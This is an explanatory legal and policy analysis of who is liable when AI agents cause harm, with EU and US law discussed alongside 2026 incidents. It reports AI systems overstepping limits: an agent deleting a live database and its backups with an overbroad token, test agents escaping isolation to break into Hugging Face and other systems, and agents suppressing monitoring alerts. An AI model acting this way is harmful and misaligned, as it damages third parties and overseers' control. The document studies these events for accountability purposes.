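On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses. The agent was supposed to be working on a test copy of the software. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, the agent deleted the data and its backups using an access token, a code that lets one program send commands to another. The token had much broader permissions than the task needed. Before the data was restored, the deletion disrupted car rental businesses that relied on PocketOS.

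Anthropic trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anysphere built it into Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS used. Railway, a cloud host, stored the database and carried out the deletion. PocketOS chose to use the agent and was responsible for its own tokens.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that failures at "two heavily-marketed vendors" had made the loss inevitable. He most likely meant Cursor and Railway, since LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* reports that he warned of risks in both AI and cloud platforms. The last column of the table counts the names in five headlines: LatestLY's, the title of the database entry, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, Particle.news's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* and Freedom of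 the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*.

| Party | Safeguard it could have added | Did Crane blame it? | Headlines naming it or its product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (developer) | Train the model to stop and ask before deleting data | Probably not | 3 of 5 |
| Anysphere (integrator) | Make Cursor wait for a person's approval before risky commands | Probably | 2 of 5 |
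| Railway (cloud host) | Delay deletions, offer narrower tokens, store backups separately | Probably | None |
| PocketOS (deployer and user) | Keep the token away from the agent, and a backup with another company | No | 3 of 5, as the victim |

Five headlines are too few to measure brand-visibility bias, and a writer has a good reason to mention which model an agent runs on. Still, none of the five named Railway, which may have had the easiest safeguard to add. Particle.news reports that Railway recovered the data and then added a delay to deletions. A delay gives the customer time to notice a mistake, whether an agent or an employee made it. Railway's software registers every request to delete a customer's data, while it would be hard for Cursor to recognise every command that might delete something.

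Suppose Railway has 100,000 customers, and each year one in 10,000 accidentally deletes a database worth $50,000. The total loss is $500,000 a year, so a delay that costs $100,000 to build is well worth it. If every customer instead paid $500 a year for a separate backup, they would spend $50 million a year. But a customer that gives an agent access to its live data may face a much higher risk. At one in 100, its expected loss is $500 a year, which equals the price of the backup. Only the customer knows how it uses agents, so the customer can't leave prevention entirely to Railway.

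Railway's role is easy to miss because it supplied no AI. The AI Incident Database lists Anthropic, Anysphere and Cursor as developers, and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. It lists Railway's interface only as one of the systems involved, because it has no field for a company that carried out an agent's command.

The sources disagree about how PocketOS contributed to the loss. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to PocketOS's decision to give an agent access to its live system. Particle.news reports that the agent found the token by searching local files after a login problem, so in that account PocketOS left the token where the agent could find it but did not give it to the agent. Either way, Crane went too far in calling the deletion inevitable, because PocketOS could have kept the token somewhere else.

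When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had violated, in what he called a confession. This confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such explanations afterwards and can easily give a plausible but wrong reason. It suggests, though, that somebody had written rules against destructive actions and relied on the model to follow them. A token with narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion even when the model ignored its instructions.

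The car rental businesses had no say in these decisions. Their contracts were presumably with PocketOS, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses against companies the claimant has no contract with. PocketOS would therefore probably face its customers' claims first, even if it could later recover some of the money from its suppliers.

### Who accessed Amazon?

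Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can search for and buy products for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity then declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

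On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents.

The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges held that Perplexity's Assistant, however advanced, is a tool and not a person, so it can't be "whoever" accessed the computer. Both the user and Perplexity remained possibilities, because the word also covers companies. As Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt's *Negligence stories*, the hard part is working out which person accessed the computer.

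To decide who accesses Amazon's store, the judges looked at whose computer contacted Amazon. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser then makes the requests to Amazon. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly, the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the store.

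This test depends more on whose computer connects to another company's system than on who controls the agent's actions. In the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the court acknowledges that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on both the user and Perplexity's servers. A user may ask only for toilet paper, while Perplexity's servers work out where to click. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own computers, the legal result could be different even if the request and the clicks were the same. Ropes & Gray therefore advises AI companies to consider where their products connect to other people's systems.

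The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, considers the ruling legally and technically correct. Its position makes sense for a law about breaking into computers, where almost everything depends on who is connecting. The same reasoning would make a poor general rule for harm by agents, because a company could shift responsibility to its users by moving some software onto their laptops, without making the agent any safer.

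The Ninth Circuit had earlier held the company Power Ventures liable under the same law for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges distinguished that case because it had mainly concerned authorization and the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers. In a comment published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Goldman warns that an agent's maker may still become the legally relevant actor if it does enough to help its users. Nobody knows how much help is enough, and he expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

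The ruling's benefit to users is also uncertain. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an AI browser. But if the user is the one accessing a website, the user is also the obvious person to sue when the website forbids it. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Perplexity could have prevented the dispute by labelling the Assistant's traffic, but a shopper who breaks Amazon's terms may not know that the company chose not to.

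The judges found only that Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under the federal law and a similar California statute. They limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in this case and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

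### A developer with no customer to blame

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had trained the models, built the test environment and set the tasks, so in the terms used for other AI products, it was the developer, deployer and user at once.

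OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to find out what the models could do before deciding which protections a public release would need. That is a sensible reason to run such a test, but the reduced safeguards made it much more important to isolate the test environment. The next table shows how OpenAI handled signs that the isolation was failing. It draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, for June 27, on Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

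| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet, both against the rules | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not grasp how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage | The security team closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
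| July 19 | Another alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The attack on Hugging Face fell between the third and fourth rows. OpenAI probably would have prevented it by pausing after any of the first three warnings until it found out how the agents were communicating. It responded to the outage, but admits that it hadn't yet understood what the message exchange and the internet access meant for containment. Restarting hacking tests at that point put other companies' systems at risk.

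California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI says that its own alert on July 19 led it to the connection, and that it then notified Hugging Face. On either account, Hugging Face discovered the attack first, since it had already disclosed it publicly on July 16.

Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Their 91-page report therefore concentrates on what the agents did. The decisions that matter most for judging OpenAI's fault were made in May and June, and outsiders still depend largely on OpenAI's own account of them.

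The agents used credentials that some Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and flaws in Hugging Face's software that nobody had reported. A jury might assign a small share of the fault to a company that ignored a known weakness, but it's hard to blame Hugging Face for not fixing flaws it had never heard of. OpenAI could have removed the danger to Hugging Face and everyone else by stopping its own test.

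Federal hacking charges are nevertheless unlikely. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, OpenAI appears to be the party that accessed Hugging Face, since there was no outside user and the agents ran on OpenAI's infrastructure. But the law also requires intentional access, and no employee decided to break in. Masnick contrasts this with the case of Robert Morris, who was convicted under the same law after he himself wrote and released a computer worm that disabled much of the early internet in 1988. The law is hard to apply when a company sets a legitimate task and its agent commits the intrusion, because it was written around a person's intention.

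### What California wants from OpenAI

On September 29, a public interest law group filed the first lawsuit over the attack. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also accuses the company of knowing that hundreds of agents were operating without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

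California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common way for a plaintiff to leave room to add parties later. It alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

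The complaint calls talk of "rogue" AI science fiction. OpenAI's report describes dangerous actions that no human directed. That description is probably accurate, but it doesn't help the company much in court because California law bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint lists incidents at the software library RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In some cases the agents allegedly reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. That figure of more than 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI defines a loss of control, since reading a forbidden web page is a much smaller problem than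 entering a hospital's files.

One of the state's two legal claims is *public nuisance*, an activity that unreasonably interferes with the public's health, safety or use of something shared, such as a factory that fouls a river. This claim suits a state that wants to stop a danger without first calculating every victim's loss. OpenAI's best answer may be that the danger has passed because it has since strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's reply that more recently, in October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts.

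The second claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta says OpenAI was breaking its own policies while assuring the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. This claim depends on what OpenAI promised as well as on what its agents did, so OpenAI could be liable for misleading the public even if a judge decided that nobody could have foreseen the attack. A company that ran an equally careless test but promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception, which gives companies a perverse incentive to describe their precautions vaguely.

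Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, he also wants the court to restore money that people and organisations lost, and asks for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The total would depend far more on how the court counts violations than on the $2,500 figure. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each of a million misled customers as one violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

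An order about testing could do more than a small penalty to prevent another attack, but it would need careful wording. If it made tests of hacking ability too risky to run, OpenAI might release a model without knowing how dangerous it was. The order could avoid that problem by requiring OpenAI to stop a test when agents reach the internet, and to restart only after somebody has explained how they did it. Such an order would have applied directly to the events of May and July.

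### Did California single out OpenAI?

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. But Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

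Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Masnick thinks the models reasonably believed what they were told. Anthropic judged them more harshly, concluding that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. This disagreement hardly matters for the companies whose systems the models entered, because Anthropic was responsible for both the models and the tests.

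CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar intrusion by one of its models, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The problem extends beyond OpenAI, but how far is harder to say, because Anthropic found its incidents only after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look for them. The other companies don't appear to have published totals comparable to OpenAI's 80.

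None of this is much of a legal defence. A driver caught speeding can still be fined even if other cars were going faster. If the whole industry had already recognised the problem, it would also be easier to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen it. The defence would be fairer if the other labs recognised the problem only after July, but OpenAI had its own warnings from May onwards.

Industry practice could help OpenAI more on reasonable care, where the company could argue that its oversight was normal. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups have testified to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain them through written instructions. Evidence that its efforts led the industry helped OpenAI win *Walters*. But in a 1932 case about tugboats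 without working radios, Learned Hand held that common practice does not settle the matter, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Bonta also had reasons unrelated to its fame to start with OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face was large and well documented, and it followed several warnings inside OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, says that when OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with him that included security commitments. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that he is also monitoring the rest of the industry. If he never acts on comparable evidence against another lab, OpenAI's complaint will look stronger.

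Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits sued several AI developers together, as OpenAI's reply seems to call for. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other groups want to block Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing AI models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and quotes their executives' warnings of catastrophe.

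Naming all five companies avoids the charge of favouritism but makes it harder to connect each one to a particular wrong. The nonprofits' complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack and four more examples. Two involve OpenAI's models and two, including a false report to the Philadelphia police, involve Anthropic's. The case against the other three companies must therefore rest on other incidents or on the general danger of the technology. An executive's warning that AI could end the world doesn't show that the company ran a particular test carelessly, only that it took the risk seriously or said it did.

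The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which the Unfair Competition Law requires of private plaintiffs but not of the attorney general. Hugging Face could probably show such a loss much more easily, but it isn't a plaintiff in either November suit.

### When a contractor runs the test

OpenAI controlled both the model and the test environment, so the company is unusually easy to hold responsible. Outside firms can also run such tests, as Trajectory Labs did in the Epoch AI incident.

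A testing firm that uses a model anyone can buy is the deployer, and is in a similar position to the software firm in the clinic case. The testing firm chose the task and the environment, and the developer may not know about the test. The developer's responsibility would depend mainly on whether the model was defective.

The case for holding the developer responsible is much stronger if the developer hires the firm and supplies an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. American courts generally hold a company liable for an employee's carelessness but not for an independent contractor's. They make exceptions, for instance when the company kept control of the relevant part of the work or the work is dangerous enough to need special precautions. Testing a powerful model's ability to hack seems to fit the second exception, although no court appears to have decided this.

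Suppose a developer sends such a model to a contractor, whose engineer forgets to disconnect the test from the internet. The agents break into a hospital's records and cause $20 million in losses. The contractor has insurance and assets worth $1 million. If only the contractor is liable, the hospital loses $19 million, and developers can save money by sending their most dangerous tests to firms that can't pay for an accident.

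If the developer is liable too, it has a reason to check the connection before handing over the model. It can also tell the contractor how the model behaved in earlier tests, which the contractor may not be able to learn otherwise. The contractor should still be responsible for its engineer's mistake, because it controls the network and can disconnect it fastest. In the Anthropic incidents, the instructions described a simulation, but the network configuration did not match that description. When one company writes the instructions and another configures the network, each can easily assume that the other has checked.

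## Laws that assign responsibility in advance: the European Union and the United States

When an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records, a court works out afterwards whether the developer or its contractor should have checked the network. Legislators can settle such questions in advance, and the European Union (EU) has two laws that do so. The AI Act gives companies duties and lets regulators fine those that neglect them, while the Product Liability Directive determines whom an injured person can claim against. In the United States, California has passed one short rule, and members of Congress have proposed several broader ones, none of which has passed.

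### How a customer becomes a provider

The AI Act's heaviest duties fall on the provider of a *high-risk* system, usually the company that developed and sells it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Hiring is also covered. The provider must assess the system's risks, test it, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. A deployer has lighter duties, mainly to follow the provider's instructions and supervise the system.

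Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- **Own name:** it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- **Substantial modification:** it changes a high-risk system in a way that the original provider's safety assessment did not plan for, the change affects the system's compliance or purpose, and the system remains high-risk.
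- **Changed purpose:** it takes a system that was not high-risk and gives it a purpose that is.

Suppose an employer buys access to a general chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk purpose, so the employer goes from being only a deployer to being the provider.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must give the new provider the information, technical access and help needed to comply. It doesn't have this duty if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough. This exception is fair to a developer whose customer ignored the sentence, but it leaves the employer responsible for documenting a model it can't inspect. In practice, the employer would have to stop using the system that way or find a more helpful developer.

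Under Article 25, a company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on what information and access it will share. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the gaps in what each company knows, and that disclosure duties don't adequately deal with responsibility spread across so many parties. The PocketOS deletion supports their argument. Even if Anthropic had described its model perfectly to Anysphere, neither company would have known about the access token in PocketOS's files.

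The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments approved that June postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems in the listed areas and August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. Article 25 has little effect until then, because it transfers duties that don't yet apply.

### The one-third rule for fine-tuning

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. Thousands of firms fine-tune such models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm becomes a model provider itself when its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. The firm's duties then cover only what it changed.

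A firm that can't find out the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for the most powerful category of models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

Few small firms will come near these thresholds. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3 × 10^25 operations. A firm that fine-tunes this model on 20 million tokens of clinic correspondence would use about 2.4 × 10^19, and would need about 400,000 times as much text to pass the threshold of 10^25.

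The Commission's rule relies on computing power, which is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a change makes a model. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. But a much lower threshold would give every small firm that adjusts a chatbot's tone the paperwork of a model developer. The rule is much better suited to deciding who documents a model's training than to deciding who should answer for an injury.

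### Whom an injured person can claim against

The new Product Liability Directive, number 2024/2853, deals with injuries. It applies to products put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules it replaces. The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it comes on a disk or runs on somebody else's computers. Character Technologies and OpenAI have argued in American courts that they sell a service rather than a product, and the directive removes most of that argument in Europe. Free and open-source software developed outside any business is exempt.

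Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Several companies can be liable for the same defect:

- The manufacturer of the product.
- The maker of a defective component, such as an AI model, that made the product defective.
- A company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on the product.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then sells it or puts it into service.
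- The importer, if the manufacturer is outside the EU.

Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and the one that pays can seek reimbursement from the others. A product's maker can agree in advance with its software supplier to waive this right if the supplier was a small enterprise when it put the software on the market. The victim can still claim against the supplier.

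Disclosure rules and presumptions help victims who can't inspect how an AI system works. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

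A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proving the defect or the causal link is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

The AI Act affects claims for damages as well as fines, because breaking one of its safety rules can lead a court to presume that the system was defective. Since the high-risk rules have been postponed, somebody injured by a high-risk system in early 2027 can't rely on duties that start in December of that year.

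Courts also consider a product's foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective and, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes, the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer generally isn't liable for a defect that arose after it sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from an update it controlled or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

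### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim. Only individuals, not companies, can claim.

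Most of the claimants in the earlier cases would therefore get nothing from it. Moffatt lost only money, Mobley alleges discrimination, and the Munich publishers are companies, as is PocketOS, which lost data it used for work. The parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot would have a much stronger claim if they could show that a defect caused the death.

Chatbots raise another difficulty because the directive treats software as a product, but not information. In a 2021 case under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was not part of its physical qualities.

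The horseradish column is a weak comparison for a chatbot that gives a wrong dose, though the chatbot's maker will draw it. A newspaper prints what somebody wrote, while a chatbot's function is to produce the answer. A program that calculates doses wrongly would be a defective product on any sensible reading, and putting the result in a full sentence shouldn't change that. No court appears to have applied the new directive to this question, since the first products it covers aren't on the market yet.

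Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, but it is not clear how many of the 27 countries will be ready on time. A directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another, so in a country that misses the deadline, judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. A victim who still lost could try to claim against the state.

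In 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered some of the excluded harms. It would have applied to claims that depend on fault, including discrimination claims. Claimants could have obtained evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. These claims remain under 27 different national laws, so a rejected applicant who suspects biased software may find evidence much harder to get in one country than in another.

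### One product under both laws

Suppose the clinic and the software firm from the methotrexate case are in the Netherlands. This time the firm has fine-tuned a large American model on old clinic correspondence and sells the booking assistant under its own brand in 2027. The assistant tells a patient to take her weekly tablets daily.

| Company | Position under the AI Act | Position under the Product Liability Directive |
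|---|---|---|
| Small software firm | Provider of a system that isn't high-risk; must make sure patients know they are talking to AI | Liable as manufacturer if the assistant was defective |
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model; must document it for firms that build on it | Liable if the model was defective and made the assistant defective |
| Clinic | Deployer | Not liable, unless it presents itself as the manufacturer; national negligence law still applies |

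The AI Act would do little to prevent this accident. Booking appointments isn't one of the high-risk uses, and the firm's fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold. If the firm instead sold the assistant to advise patients on their medicines, it would probably be a medical device and could therefore be high-risk. A hospital that used the assistant to decide which emergency patients to treat first would change its purpose to a high-risk one and become its provider under Article 25.

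Under the directive, a company that is liable only because it modified someone else's product can argue that the harm came from something it did not change. This firm is also liable because it sells the assistant as its own, so it cannot avoid liability by arguing that the wrong dose came from the original model and was unaffected by its fine-tuning. That argument can help it only when it seeks recourse from the developer.

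The developer has a similar defence. A component maker isn't liable if the defect came from the design of the product that contains its component, and the developer will argue that the booking assistant should have had a medicines filter. The patient can ask the court for the developer's test results, which showed the model confidently stating wrong doses. An expert could put the patient's question to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. If both gave the daily dose, her claim against the developer would be much stronger.

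That claim matters because the small firm may have no money. The patient can collect her whole loss from the developer if the model was defective, but not if the only fault was the missing filter. Joint and several liability doesn't help her in that case, because it applies only among companies that are each liable.

### Why the law follows the brand

Both EU laws deliberately make a company responsible for a product that carries its name, as the old product liability rules did. In one case under the old rules, a coffee machine caught fire in a Finnish home. A Romanian company in the Philips group had made the machine, which carried the Philips and Saeco trademarks. The owner's insurer paid for the damage and then sued Philips, which said it was not the producer. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that a company counts as the producer if it has put its name on a product or allowed somebody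 else to, even if it doesn't present itself as the producer in any other way.

The court reasoned that a company that puts its name on a product uses its reputation to make the product more attractive, and can fairly be held responsible in return. Holding the brand's owner responsible is also practical, because buyers can see the brand but can't trace the factory, while the owner chose the factory, has a contract with it and can demand changes. Otherwise, a company could sell dangerous goods under a trusted name and send injured customers to a supplier they had never heard of.

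This rule differs from the brand-visibility bias found in incident records. The company that pays the victim can recover the money from whoever was actually at fault, which a company named in a headline can't do. The rule also depends on whose name is on the product, however obscure that name is. In the Dutch example, the rule applies to the small firm, and the developer isn't liable just because it is famous.

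The brand is harder to identify on software than on a coffee machine. Many firms sell chatbots that show only the customer's name, so a patient might see just a window headed "Ask your clinic". Someone could then argue that the clinic had presented itself as the manufacturer, although it never saw the software's code. A notice such as "powered by", followed by the developer's name, raises the question of whether the developer has presented itself as the manufacturer of the whole assistant. The notice reads more like a component label, but after the Philips ruling a careful developer would think about where it lets its name appear.

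### California removes one excuse

California's Assembly Bill 316 is the only American measure covered here that is in force. Since January 1, 2026, it has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers everyone from the company that trained a model to the person who gave it a task. The law doesn't create a new reason to sue, so the plaintiff must still prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

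The main objection is that the rule changes very little. Defendants may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company that can't say "the agent did it on its own" can still argue, using much of the same evidence, that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did. Courts had also been unreceptive to the forbidden argument even without such a law, as in Air Canada's case in British Columbia.

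The rule may matter more to juries, because a defendant in California can no longer encourage jurors to blame the AI itself, as some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did. But when those mock jurors had to reassign the AI's share of the blame, they often moved it to the victim or the user, so a company could still benefit if jurors feel that the AI was partly to blame.

### The AI LEAD Act: developers first

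In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a much broader bill, the *AI LEAD Act*. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue over them in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defect would be strict, applying even if the developer had taken "all possible care".

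A deployer would be liable in the same way as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a judge would have to dismiss the deployer from the federal case, as long as the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place and then try to recover the money. A clinic would therefore have good reason to check whether its software supplier could pay for an accident.

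The bill defines a substantial modification narrowly, as a change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the system's purpose, function, design or manner of use. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service has anticipated fine-tuning, so fine-tuning through that service is unlikely to qualify. The small software firm would probably still be liable, because it designed and produced its own AI system and so counts as a developer.

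The bill refers to "the developer" as if there were only one, but the booking assistant has two, the software firm and the model's developer. If the firm is bankrupt and the model's developer is rich, it is unclear whether the clinic leaves the case or stands in for the firm.

Another clause makes a developer and deployer who both contributed to a harm "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which is contradictory. If a patient lost $1 million and the deployer was 40% at fault, a court could order the deployer to pay the full $1 million because liability is "joint and several", or $400,000 because it covers only the "portion of harm" the deployer caused.

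The bill also doesn't cover deployers who are careless but neither modify nor misuse the AI system, such as the clinic whose receptionist noticed an odd reply from the assistant and told nobody. The patient could still sue the clinic for negligence under state law, which the bill would override only where the two conflict, but she might then need to file two lawsuits over the same injury.

Opponents mainly object to the cost. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says companies could decide for themselves how to make their products safe. This reply is convincing for careless design, where a claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative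 existed. It is less convincing for strict liability, where the bill does not expressly require this proof and a careful developer could still lose.

The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025, according to ModernAction's page tracking the bill, which lists no scheduled vote. Like every bill introduced in this Congress, it will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless it passes before then.

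The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that supports developer liability, has written a template bill for US states. The bill would treat the developer of a frontier model, one of the most powerful AI models, as its manufacturer unless someone else has substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability along the supply chain. In the Dutch example, liability under the bill would fall first on the company that trained the model, rather than on the small firm whose name is on the product, as it does under the European rules.

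### Harm to people outside the chain

Two later drafts focus on people who never bought or used the AI system. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

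Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a narrower draft called the CLAIM Act in October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft is meant to clarify developers' liability for harm their AI agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue. Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

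There is a good reason to treat outsiders differently from customers, who can choose another product, demand a lower price or negotiate the terms. Hugging Face could do none of these before OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It also had no access to the test records, so proving carelessness would have been much harder for it than for a customer with its own logs.

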